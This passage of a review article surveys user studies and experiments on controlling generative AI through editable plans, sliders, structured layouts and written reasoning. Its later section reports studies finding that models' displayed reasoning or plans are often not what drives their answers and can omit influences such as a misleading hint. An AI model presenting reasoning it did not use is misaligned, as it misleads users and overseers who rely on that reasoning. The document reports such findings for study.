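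The three parts add up to the original activations because $\varepsilon$ contains everything the concepts miss. The split itself therefore discards nothing, which helps explain the modest loss in performance. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and in smaller experiments the loss didn't grow with scale. Information can also bypass the concepts through $\varepsilon$, so Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped it during training to reduce the model's reliance on it. The unnamed concepts can still carry a trace of something the user has turned down.

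## Do people get more control over the result?

Moving a box or steering a vector shows what a system can do, but not whether people get what they want from it. User studies have measured this in several ways. *Felt control* is how much control people say they had. *Measured success* is how often the result meets a goal that someone else can check. *Judged quality* is how good the finished work looks to people who don't know which tool produced it. These measures don't always agree. For example, a person can feel in control of a dial that has little effect, or get a better result from a tool they find confusing.

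### reComposer's plan and its dial

reComposer, the image tool that Li and colleagues published in November 2026, starts with a conversation instead of a picture. Its planner, a Gemini language model, reads the request, asks about whatever is unclear, and lists the assumptions it would otherwise make silently. For an animated character, these might include the character's age and the style of the animation. The user can correct an assumption, accept it or carry on without responding.

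The planner then builds a set of cards, which Li and colleagues call plan elements. There are ten types, including subject, composition, background, palette, lighting and typography. The planner picks the types that suit the task, so a realistic scene may get a lighting card but a flat icon doesn't. Each card opens an editor that fits its content. In the composition card, the user drags and resizes objects or sketches an arrangement. In the palette card, the user works with colour swatches or takes the colours from a reference picture. If the user asks for something vaguer, such as a "softer" character, the planner proposes changes to several cards at once for the user to review.

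The influence dial has four settings. "None" switches a card off, "Guide" lets the image model reinterpret it, "Strong" allows small departures to keep the picture coherent, and "Locked" is an instruction to match the card as closely as possible. On the park poster, a user might lock the lettering and leave the palette at "Guide". The software puts these settings into one long prompt for the image model, along with preview pictures from some of the cards. The model can therefore fail to follow a "Locked" setting, unlike a coordinate in an SVG file, which fixes a position exactly.

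### The forgotten clay style

Li and colleagues recruited eight people from their own organisation who make images at work, including graphic designers, an engineer and a marketing manager. Each brought a task from their job, such as a set of stickers or a technical diagram, and worked on it in both reComposer and a chat interface. The researchers balanced the order of the tools so that practice wouldn't favour either one.

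The eight participants made an average of 11.4 edits in reComposer and 4.8 in the chat interface. Seven adjusted the influence dial, and six wanted to use reComposer in their work. One said that existing tools felt too clumsy for precise work.

In the chat interface, the first picture often determined details that the participant hadn't thought about. This is a form of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to whatever one sees first. The marketing manager wanted a clay style for a mobile game graphic, to match the playful look of earlier campaigns, but forgot to put it in the prompt. The model produced an animated style instead, and the manager didn't correct it during the session. When the researchers pointed this out, the manager was surprised and asked for clay. An account manager who was making a picture for staff training accepted the faces and uniforms that the model generated,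 and described their own part as just reacting to what it had already created.

reComposer lists its assumptions before it draws the full picture, when the user's own idea is still fresh. A card that said "animated" would probably have reminded the marketing manager about the clay. Li and colleagues didn't count how often people drifted from their first idea in either tool, though, so the story illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. A written assumption might anchor people too, if it sounds reasonable enough.

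### Do more edits mean more control?

Participants may have made more edits in reComposer because each change worked and encouraged them to try another, or because the plan gave them more to fix. The chat sessions offer some support for the first explanation. At least two participants had to start again because the model had stopped making the changes they asked for, and one found that a request to zoom in could change the whole layout. But the two edit counts aren't directly comparable, because a single chat message can ask for three changes that might take three separate edits in reComposer. The study also didn't record whether each edit brought the picture closer to what the person wanted, which would be a better measure.

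People can edit a great deal and still feel less in control. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) tested Atelier, a photo editor in which a model turns a request such as "more dramatic" into ordinary editing controls with suggested values. Twelve experienced image editors used these controls and also set up their own in the same program. They strongly preferred the AI's controls and adjusted its suggestions substantially, but reported significantly less control than when they chose everything themselves. In interviews, some couldn't tell why the AI proposed a particular control or value.

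The different baselines help explain why this result differs from reComposer's. Li and colleagues compared an AI's draft plan with a chat interface, where users could only describe what they wanted, while Amin and colleagues compared an AI's draft with manual work. An AI-drafted plan may well give people more control than a chat but less than doing the job by hand.

People can feel more in control of an AI agent when they can edit its plan, even if they hardly change it. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people an AI agent for Microsoft Excel, once with a plan mode and once without. In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and then wrote a plan of up to seven short steps, which users could rewrite, delete or reorder. Only two people edited the plan directly, and only ten changed the first plan in any way, including through the chat. Yet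 14 spoke positively about being able to edit it, and participants generally thought they could steer the agent better in plan mode.

Much of participants' influence came from answering the agent's questions, which a count of edits would miss. They answered 88 of its 99 questions, and those answers contained 44% of the requirements they gave in plan mode. Without the plan, they stated 41% of their requirements only after the agent had changed the spreadsheet, compared with 14% in plan mode.

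The finished workbooks nevertheless had similar features and used similar data in both modes, whether people were making a household budget or choosing a holiday, and people were about equally satisfied. The tasks took only about ten minutes each, and counting features can't show whether a budget suits the person who will use it. Still, the study found a clear preference for planning but no matching difference in the results.

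In *SHRIMP* (2026), a paper on robot plans, 22 participants said that being able to step through and edit the plan gave them more control over it. One also said editing was unnecessary in a trial where the robot's tracking had already put the objects in the right positions.

### Sliders that suggest what to change

Writers often know that a draft sounds wrong without knowing what to ask for. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), introduced in October, gives them sliders for the draft's style. The system writes 30 versions of the requested text and finds up to three dimensions along which the model's internal activity varies most across them. A second language model names each dimension by comparing examples from its two ends. Moving a slider changes the draft through activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity.

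Sixteen people each revised five texts with DimSteer and with ordinary prompts to the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Four of the texts were the same for everyone, and each participant chose the fifth. Both tools could highlight the differences between drafts.

| Measure | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Median effort (1 to 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Median perceived success (1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Mean time per text | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
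| Median changes per text | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt more in control with this tool | 7 people | 9 people |
| Would choose it for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

Here, more changes didn't mean more work. Dividing the time by the number of changes gives roughly 43 seconds for each slider change and 98 seconds for each new prompt, including waiting for the model. But although slider changes took less effort, people didn't feel much more in control. Those who preferred prompts valued the freedom to explain exactly what they wanted.

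The study made this disadvantage of sliders larger than it needed to be. The full version of DimSteer also accepts typed instructions, but Mallavarapu and Gu wanted to test the sliders separately, so they told participants to rely on them. Several participants asked for both sliders and typed instructions.

The sliders also showed people options they hadn't considered. Before seeing them, participants wrote down what they intended to change. All 16 later agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One wanted a description of a thunderstorm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't find the word, and then saw a slider called "Dissonance". Participants may not have wanted some of these changes until the sliders suggested them, which isn't necessarily a fault in a tool for creative writing.

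Participants stopped revising each text once they were satisfied with it, and nobody outside the study judged the finished texts. DimSteer therefore shows that people reached a version they liked with less effort, but it doesn't show that the version was better.

### Widgets made from the user's own words

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the user-interface conference UIST, describes *Malleable Prompting*, a technique that turns parts of a user's prompt into controls. If a user types "write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", the software can turn "funny" into a slider and "3 paragraphs" into a number with buttons to raise or lower it. Other phrases become on-off switches or menus, and users can select any words and attach a control to them.

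Numbers and menu choices simply replace the old words in the prompt. A slider changes how the model picks each word $w$. The software calculates the word's probability with "funny" in the prompt, $p_1(w)$, and without it, $p_0(w)$, and then scales the difference:

$$\log p_\lambda(w) = \log p_0(w) + \lambda\,\big[\log p_1(w) - \log p_0(w)\big]$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the word "funny" has no effect, and at $\lambda = 1$ it works as it would in an ordinary prompt. The slider goes up to 3. If "glitter" has a 1% chance of being the next word without "funny" and a 2% chance with it, then at $\lambda = 3$ the 1% doubles three times, to 8%, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

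In a test without users, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly each text showed the requested quality. Raising the slider by one point on a seven-point scale increased the rating by an average of 0.61 points. Writing a number into the prompt instead, such as "formality: 2/7", increased the rating by an average of 0.32 points per step.

Their user study had a stricter measure of success than DimSteer's. Twelve people tried to reproduce finished texts by prompting with the widgets and with a chat interface, and the order varied between people. Each target had four features to match, such as its tone, format and intended reader. Two raters who didn't know which tool had produced a text checked it for each feature. Texts made with widgets matched an average of 3.61 features, against 3.31 with chat.

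That improvement, from about 83% to 90% of the features, is modest compared with the difference in how much control participants felt they had, which they rated 6.25 out of 7 with widgets and 4.08 with chat. The gain may be modest partly because chat users were already close to the maximum score. The widget version also highlighted the words that each control had affected and kept a map of earlier drafts, so the higher rating can't be credited to the widgets alone. Zhang and colleagues also built the targets from the same list of preferences that had guided the widgets' design, which probably suited the task to the widgets.

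### What independent judges preferred

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021), an early controlled study, is still among the best evidence that editable steps can improve the finished work. The study divided writing tasks into steps, with a separate request to Google's language model LaMDA for each step. One task was to turn blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly and useful review. The first step listed the presenter's problems, the second suggested improvements for each problem, and the third combined everything into a paragraph. Users could correct the lists before the next step used them. A second task was to make flashcards for a trip to Paris, going from situations to English sentences and then to French translations.

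Each of 20 participants did one of the tasks twice, once with the chain and once with a single text box connected to the same model. They rated their control at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box. With the text box, they reran the model without changing anything 51% of the time, hoping for a better answer, compared with 36% with the chain. When they made changes, they mostly refined the model's text in the chain, but in the text box they more often deleted it and tried again.

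Two people who hadn't taken part then compared each participant's two results without knowing which tool had produced each one. One person preferred the chained result in 85% of cases, and the other person preferred it in 80%.

We can't tell from these preferences how much the editing contributed. The chain also made the model's job easier by splitting it into small tasks, so an unedited chain might have beaten the text box too. Wu and colleagues didn't test that. The splitting helped LaMDA more than it would help current models, which can usually write such a review in one go. A similar experiment today would probably find a smaller difference.

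reComposer has no comparable result. Li and colleagues ran automatic benchmarks on the system without any users, but didn't ask independent judges to rate the images that their participants made.

### When editing a plan makes it worse

Everyday errands have a right answer, so researchers can check whether editing a plan helps. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise an AI agent on six simulated errands. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

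Three of the errands began with a flawed plan and three with a perfect one. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. The last four columns give the percentage of errands that ended correctly.

| Errand | Original plan | Edited plan | No involvement | Edited plan only | Checked actions only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
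| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

Editing clearly helped only with the currency exchange. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one transaction. Users could fix this by splitting the step in two. Even so, at most 13% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result.

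Editing clearly did harm with the alarms. The original plan was perfect, so edits could not improve it. Across all the errands, people deleted steps 394 times and added them only 183 times, so some may have removed details that looked unnecessary but that the agent needed. The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. Its plan was also perfect, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could catch this by checking the agent's actions, but not by editing the plan alone.

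An edit gives users control only if they can predict its effect. The tutorial included the odd rule of one action per step, which nobody would guess from reading an ordinary list. By contrast, most people know what will happen when they drag a dog's bounding box to the right.

Editing didn't help people judge which plans to trust, either. In a study by He and colleagues, participants said whether each plan would lead to a correct outcome, and were right if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Someone who trusted all six original plans would be right half the time, and participants were right about 50% of the time whether or not they could edit. On the three errands with flawed original plans, between 3% and 27% gave the right answer, depending on the group and the errand. People who edited plans were less confident in them, but no more accurate. A neat list of steps can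 apparently anchor people's judgment much as a finished picture does.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study appeared. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, so users would have fewer errors to correct and more good plans that their edits could make worse. The errands also gave users little to add, because the instructions already contained everything the agent needed. Users have more to add to a household budget or a marketing picture, since only they know which expenses matter or that the picture should look like clay.

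### Decisions people leave to the model

More control isn't always welcome. In Li and colleagues' study, an engineer making a figure for a presentation had firm views about its audience but left the colours to the model, saying they weren't good with them. Other participants skipped questions they had no strong feelings about. Eight of the 12 people who tried Malleable Prompting preferred plain prompts for simple, well-defined tasks. One of He and colleagues' participants doubted that people need to see the whole plan "as long as the job gets done".

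Some people also want the model to surprise them. Three of Wu and colleagues' participants said they preferred the open text box for trying out ideas. However, five of the 20 strayed so far from their task while using it that the researchers had to remind them several times to return.

Leaving a decision to the model is different from not noticing that the model has made it. The engineer knew that the model would choose the colours, whereas the marketing manager didn't realise that it had chosen the style. A plan can let users delegate deliberately if it shows them the default without requiring an answer. When a user skips a question, Kumar and colleagues' agent never asks it again, but adds an assumption to the plan, where the user can still change it. A designer in Li and colleagues' study saw from reComposer's assumptions that the model planned to draw a technical diagram in an isometric,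 three-dimensional style, realised that they wanted a flat one, and went back to change it.

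## Does an edit change what it should, and nothing else?

When a user moves the dog on the park poster, the dog should appear in its new box (edit adherence), and the woman, the title and the trees should look as they did before (preservation). A researcher can test both with one pair of pictures by changing a single field, keeping the seed and the rest of the file the same, and comparing the outputs.

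For adherence, researchers can reuse the detector and the overlap score (IoU) from BBQ's box test. To test preservation, software compares the two pictures everywhere outside the edit:

$$D = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{p \in U} \left| y'_p - y_p \right|$$

Here $U$ is the set of pixels outside the dog's old and new boxes, and $y_p$ and $y'_p$ are the colours of pixel $p$ before and after the edit. The two boxes take up about 9% of the poster, so $D$ covers the other 91%.

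The ideal $D$ isn't always zero, because the dog's shadow falls outside its box and should move too. $D$ also needs a baseline, which can be measured by rendering the unedited file with a new seed and comparing two pictures that share only the file. An edit that scores nearly as high has preserved very little. Human raters are a useful further check, since a tree that shifts by two pixels raises $D$ although few people would notice.

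A good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on the other. In the molecule experiments, for example, a concept bottleneck doubled the success rate of edits, but the edits also changed almost half of the other concepts, perhaps because of concept leakage.

BBQ's published scores don't show whether an edit changes what it should or whether it leaves everything else alone. Kachlon and colleagues measured box accuracy, which was a little over half of what real photographs score, on images the model generated from scratch. They didn't move a box in an existing file and measure what changed.

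### Redrawing the poster from the same noise

After an edit, BBQ renders the revised file with the same seed, without using the old picture as input. Any resemblance between the old and new pictures therefore comes from the shared starting noise and the unchanged parts of the file.

At each step of removing the noise, the network $v_\theta$ takes the current noisy picture $y_t$ and the file $z$, and the software moves the picture a distance $\Delta$ against the predicted direction:

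$$y_{t-\Delta} = y_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(y_t, t, z)$$

With the edited file $z'$, the first step starts from the same noise but gives a slightly different result. The second step starts from that result, so the difference can grow or shrink from there. The file describes the woman's red coat in detail, which steers both runs towards much the same coat. It may contain almost nothing about the trees behind her, so they are less constrained.

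Long files therefore help, because details specified in the caption aren't left to the noise. Gutflaish and colleagues built FIBO, BBQ's predecessor, to follow captions of more than 1,000 words.

Nothing guarantees that the rest of the picture will stay the same, though. The training loss is computed on one picture at a time and has no term that penalizes changes outside the edit, and the network has no layers that confine a field's influence to its box. The dog may also change, because the model generates it from a different patch of noise in its new position. It should still be a brown terrier, but its markings may differ, which matters if the poster is advertising a particular dog.

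Kachlon and colleagues show examples of moving a fire hydrant, turning a goose black and making a scene's palette warmer, and describe the rest of each scene as "largely unchanged". The pictures show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

Bria AI also offers a separate editing model. Its inputs are the source picture and the user's instruction, which another model first converts into JSON. A renderer that receives the picture can copy details missing from the file, such as the dog's markings, but it can also copy things that should have changed, such as the shadow where the dog used to be.

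Some systems check the finished image and try again. The survey *Agentic Visual Generation* describes SLD, which responds to a mismatch in the result by deciding again how to sample the image. If the new attempt uses fresh noise, it may put a dog in its assigned box but change everything around it.

Users don't always want an edit to preserve everything else exactly. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a designer tries new fonts in an infographic with the composition card set to "Strong" instead of "Locked". The circular arrangement stays, but its details vary slightly, which gives her other layouts to consider.

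### When the boxes contradict the hug

Some edits make a file contradict itself. When a user pulls apart the boxes of Kachlon and colleagues' two hugging people, for example, the file might change like this (the numbers are invented):

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Man's box | 0.28, 0.20, 0.52, 0.95 | 0.28, 0.20, 0.52, 0.95 |
| Woman's box | 0.44, 0.24, 0.66, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.24, 0.94, 0.95 |
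| Action | hugging | hugging |

The boxes used to overlap by 8% of the picture's width and are now 20% apart, but the file still describes the two people as hugging.

The system could render the file as it stands. The user's edit is then the only change to the file, but the renderer has to resolve the contradiction, and the user can't see or predict how. It might draw two people with their arms around nothing, or leave them embracing in the middle, outside both boxes. It might stretch their arms across the gap, which would be wrong for a family portrait but could be what the user wants in a surrealist picture.

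BBQ's Refine mode is meant to repair the rest of the file instead. It can replace "hugging" with something that two people can do at a distance, and adjust their poses to match. The picture will probably make sense, but "hugging" has no single correct replacement. The couple could end up waving, arguing or walking away from each other, so an edit to their position also changes the story. A user who read a list of the changed lines could catch this. Kachlon and colleagues don't report how often the repairs match what users meant.

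Asking the user keeps the decision with them but interrupts their work. If every drag of a box prompted a question, dragging would lose much of its advantage over typing. reComposer interrupts less because the user reviews related edits together and uses an influence dial to set in advance which card takes priority. In one example, the image model followed a locked composition strictly but reimagined the subject, which was set to "Guide".

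A system can only ask about a conflict it detects. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models were poor at noticing when someone had altered their written reasoning, and struggled to identify how it had changed. A contradiction in a short file should be easier to spot, but having ordinary software flag every field that mentions an object whose box has moved would be safer.

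The number of reasonable repairs is a good guide to whether the system should interrupt the user with a question. When the dog moves across the poster, the system hardly needs to ask before changing "at the woman's side" to "several steps from the woman", because the new box almost determines the wording. It should ask about the hug, which has several reasonable repairs.

### Plans unlike any in training

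Repairing the file also keeps it closer to the renderer's training data. Kachlon and colleagues took each caption and its boxes from the same image, so people described as hugging would nearly always have had touching or overlapping boxes. Training adjusted $v_\theta(y_t, t, z)$ only for files $z$ that described real images, so it included no correct picture for a contradictory file, and the result depends on how the network generalises. A consistent file can also be unusual, such as one that gives the dog a box four times as tall as it is wide.

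Language models have the same difficulty with plans that are correct but unfamiliar. In October 2026, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, gave a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, two plans for adding seven-digit numbers. Both give the right answer to 1,234,561 + 1,323,212, which is 2,557,773:

| Step | Familiar plan | Unfamiliar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Split the numbers | 1,234,560 + 1 and 1,323,210 + 2 | 1,000,000 + 234,561 and 1,000,000 + 323,212 |
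| Add the large parts | (123,456 + 132,321) × 10 = 2,557,770 | 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 |
| Add the remainders | 1 + 2 = 3 | 234,561 + 323,212 = 557,773 |
| Combine | 2,557,773 | 2,557,773 |

The researchers trained the model on 10,000 examples of each operation in the familiar plan and gave it no extra training for the unfamiliar one. Compared with answering directly, the model did substantially better with the familiar plan but often worse with the unfamiliar one, where its accuracy fell from one step to the next. A person could easily prefer the unfamiliar plan, since adding the millions takes no effort.

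The experiment shows that a correct plan isn't enough if the model can't carry out the steps reliably. But the extra training favoured the familiar plan, so we can't conclude that one way of splitting numbers is better in itself.

Tong and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with small networks that they trained from scratch on arithmetic modulo 17, where counting goes back to 0 after 16. The networks learned three operations: add 1, double, and subtract 3. The researchers then asked for $2x - 1$, which the networks had never seen as a single task. Carrying out the three learned operations in order gives this result. So does a plan of the same length that starts with two operations new to the networks, $x + 2$ and then $2x - 2$, and ends by subtracting 3.

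With 64 worked examples in the prompt, the familiar plan had an error rate of 0.8%, the unfamiliar plan 89.8%, and direct answering 96.5%. Random guessing would be wrong about 94% of the time, so the unfamiliar plan was only slightly better than guessing or using no plan in this test.

Errors in a plan also add up. If $q_k$ is the chance that step $k$ fails after all the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of a wrong final answer is limited by their sum:

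$$e \le \sum_k q_k$$

A single edited step that the model can't perform makes this sum large, however reliable the other steps are. This may partly explain why small changes to SWE-agent's standard plan disrupted some models so badly.

### Reaching a value and hitting it

A control can produce a wide range of outputs without working correctly. Suppose a representation has a field for colour saturation, from 0 to 100%. A user who tries many settings might get everything from grey pictures to garish ones, yet the picture at 80% could still be greyer than the one at 20%.

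Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a study led by Apple researchers, separate these two properties. For a starting context $x_0$, the *reachable set* contains every measured value that some request $u$ can produce:

$$R(x_0) = \{\, h(\phi(x_0, u)) : u \in \mathcal{U} \,\}$$

Here $\phi$ is the model, $h$ is a measurement such as the number of objects in a picture, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of allowed requests. The model is *controllable* over a range of values if it can reach every value in that range from any starting context. It is *calibrated* if the value it produces matches the one requested.

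The researchers estimated the reachable sets by sampling. To find each of $N$ bands of values that comes up with probability at least $p$, and to miss none of them with confidence $1 - \delta$, they need at least this many samples:

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With ten bands of saturation, a probability of 5% for each and 95% confidence, that comes to 104 pictures.

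Cheng and colleagues asked two image models, FLUX-s and SDXL, for specific saturation percentages. The resulting images covered the whole range of saturation, but the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Changing the number changed the picture, so the control wasn't decorative in the sense defined earlier, but the change in saturation was close to random.

To test object counts, the researchers asked for 0 to 20 objects of 80 kinds on a white background. With FLUX-s, the correlation was above 0.9, so larger requests reliably produced more objects, but the count was still typically off by 3.52. (Two random numbers from 0 to 20 differ by about seven on average.) A user could learn to compensate for this error if it is consistent, for instance by asking for 12 objects to get 10, but could not do the same for saturation.

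Feedback didn't always correct the output either. In one exchange, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for a text with a formality of 96.31%, and its first attempt scored 99.72%. They told the model its score and that the text was too formal, but the next three attempts scored 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%. Its second attempt was "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", and it gave the same sentence on its fifth and final attempt.

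Even so, Qwen3-4B was the best of the three language models compared. Given five examples and up to five turns, it covered the full range of formality with a typical error of 9 percentage points.

These experiments used ordinary prompts, so they don't measure how well a renderer trained on numeric fields would do. The models were also fairly small. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* notes that none had more than 14 billion parameters, which leaves out the models that many people use daily. The distinction between reach and calibration still matters for any slider, because a demonstration of only the two ends of its range doesn't test calibration.

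### Is the plan on the screen the one in use?

The most direct way to test whether a model uses its written plan is to change the plan and see whether the answer changes too. Researchers first did this extensively with *chain-of-thought reasoning*, the steps a language model writes before it answers.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The reasoning clearly mattered in one problem, where 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead of the correct 7.2%. The available answers didn't include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

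Writing out its reasoning first changed a model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on that reasoning.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on judging whether short texts were positive or negative, and found that only 14.1% of the model's written steps were necessary for the answer. When told to explain why each step was necessary, the model wrote more steps, but the share rose only to 15.4%. The task is easy enough to do without any reasoning, so the figure would probably be higher on harder problems. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that cutting the text off at steps it classed as confabulated often left the final answer at least as accurate. Many of these steps seem to come after the model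 has already reached its answer.

A changed answer is harder to interpret than an unchanged one. *LIFT* (2025) notes that an unnatural or inconsistent step can disturb everything after it, so the answer may change because the edit was strange rather than because the model used its content. In the most informative tests, the experimenter therefore predicts the exact new answer.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited structured plans much like the ones a user might edit, returned each plan to the model with the original material, and compared the model's answer with the one the edited plan implied. In one task, a language model graded a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false and adding up the points. If someone flips an item, simple arithmetic gives the correct new grade. The other tasks were checking a claim through a list of sub-questions,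 checking a statement against a table, and predicting a program's output by tracing its variables.

They tested 12 models. On three of the four tasks, the models' answers matched their own plans much more often than they matched both the original and the edited plan. The average gap was around 18 to 23 percentage points. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B:

| Task | Answer matches its own plan | Answer matches the edited plan |
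|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 83% | 83% |
| Fact-checking | 45% | 12% |
| Checking a table | 66% | 77% |
| Predicting code output | 74% | 17% |

The model had to use the rubric to work out the grade, because the points were attached to the rubric's items. On the code task, it could ignore the trace and predict the output from the program itself, which was still in the prompt. A model that is good at reading code can make more use of the program. Among the Qwen models, the gap on the code task grew from 13 percentage points at the smallest size to 58 at the largest, though it did not grow with every increase in size.

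Telling the models to prioritize the plan did not reliably help. With the strongest wording, the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B followed both versions of the plan rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training the model on examples where edits were followed raised the share to 73% in chemistry grading but left it at 29% in fact-checking.

Taking the last step away from the model worked much better. Somov and colleagues had the model pass the plan to a small program that calculated the answer, and in most cases the gap fell below three percentage points. The answer then depends only on the plan, but this method only works when a fixed rule can turn the plan into the answer, which is true of a rubric but not of an outline for an article.

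An edit can also work when the original text was a poor record of how the model reached its answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which Qwen3-4B followed a chain of invented facts and wrote down each step. Changing a step in the text changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases.

The researchers then changed the network's internal activations instead of the words. They recorded activations from a run in which the model wrote a different step and copied them into the original run at the matching words. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. Using the same method to change the underlying fact in the prompt succeeded only 83% of the time, so the written steps carried most of the effect this method could detect.

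The 88.2% is the better guide to whether a user's edit will work, because the user changes the plan's text. The 76.9% more directly measures whether the steps were feeding into the answer as the model wrote them, which is what someone who only reads the plan wants to know. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the internal test's success rate fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones, so a long, careful-looking chain from a weak model may be the least informative kind.

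Nearly all of these results come from open models, because researchers need full access to the reasoning to change it. The results don't show how often the strongest commercial models depart from their written plans.

### How an unused plan misleads its reader

People usually check whether a plan is sensible and whether the output agrees with it, but a plan the model didn't use can pass both checks. In Somov and colleagues' code task, the trace and the predicted output can agree because the model derived both from the same program, even if the trace had no effect on the prediction.

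A plan can also be accurate but omit something that affected the output. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model changes its answer to match a misleading hint in the prompt, but its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. Editing depends on what the paper calls *necessity*, meaning that changing the reasoning changes the answer. Inspection depends on a separate property, *completeness*, meaning that the reasoning includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer.

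Suppose the brief for the article about the park road mentions that the client owns a café by the park gate. Every edit to the outline might change the article as intended, but the article could still favour the café throughout, and a reader checking the outline for bias would find none.

The risk is greater after a correction because the person now has a reason to trust the result. A doctor who fixes a wrong entry in a diagnostic checklist will expect the diagnosis to take it into account. Somov and colleagues found that models generally followed edits that introduced an error into a correct plan more reliably than edits that repaired a faulty one. Most users want to make repairs, so showing that the answer changes when a correct plan is broken can overstate how useful the editor will be.

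Users can test this with an edit whose effect they already know. If a rubric item is worth two points, switching it from true to false should lower the grade by exactly two points. If the grade stays the same, the displayed rubric didn't determine it, even if the two agreed closely before the edit.

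## What can the representation not express?

A layout contains so little information that a renderer can follow it exactly and still have to supply most of the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1000, like the one FLUX 3 Image uses, each coordinate takes about 10 bits, which can distinguish 1,024 values. A box's four coordinates take about 40 bits, and an RGB colour takes another 24. The poster's dog needs about 64 bits for its position, size and colour, and a layout with 50 such regions needs about 3,200. An uncompressed colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 25 million bits, nearly 8,000 times as many.

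Descriptions narrow the gap only a little. Gutflaish and colleagues report that FIBO's captions average 1,160 tokens (words or pieces of words). Even if each token carried 17 bits, enough to choose one from a vocabulary of 131,072, a caption of that length would hold fewer than 20,000 bits. The actual number is far lower because English is predictable.

But the comparison overstates the loss. Most of the 25 million bits are redundant. Neighbouring pixels on a lawn, for example, have almost the same colour. The renderer also needs no instructions for much of the scene, because it has learned from millions of photographs that, for instance, terriers have four legs. Some image compression systems rely on this kind of learned knowledge. *StableCodec* (2025) reports that an earlier system, PerCo, produced realistic pictures from 0.003 bits per pixel. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, that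 is about 3,100 bits, almost the same number as the boxes and colours of a 50-region layout require.

A realistic output can differ from the original, so it is not evidence that the representation recorded what mattered. In *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) compressed images of 256 by 256 pixels to as few as 16 bits, which can distinguish only 65,536 images. A vision–language model scored the results out of 100. As the bit rate decreased, scores stayed at about 87 for recognisable content and about 70 for quality, while consistency with the original fell from 61.5 to 17.2. At 16 bits, changing the starting noise could change what the objects were or where they stood.

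A layout leaves out details, so many pictures can fit the same one. The entry "brown terrier, trotting" fits a dog with any markings, facing either way, with any paw forward, and the random seed determines which one appears. Reusing the seed reproduces the same dog, but the user can't change the dog's markings by editing the seed.

### What the layout loses from the request

Suppose a user asks for a poster that feels lonely, but the layout contains only boxes, colours and object names. In a strict bottleneck, the renderer receives only the layout, so it never gets the word "lonely".

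Information theory offers a way to measure this loss. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits that $A$ reveals about $B$. Let $X$ be the request, $Z$ the layout that the planner makes from it, and $Y$ the picture the user wants (not the one the renderer produces, which was $y$ earlier). We can count what the request and the layout together reveal about $Y$ in either order:

$$I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y \mid X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

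The planner works only from the request, so the layout reveals nothing about $Y$ that the request doesn't, and $I(Z;Y \mid X) = 0$. That leaves

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = I(X;Y) - I(Z;Y)$$
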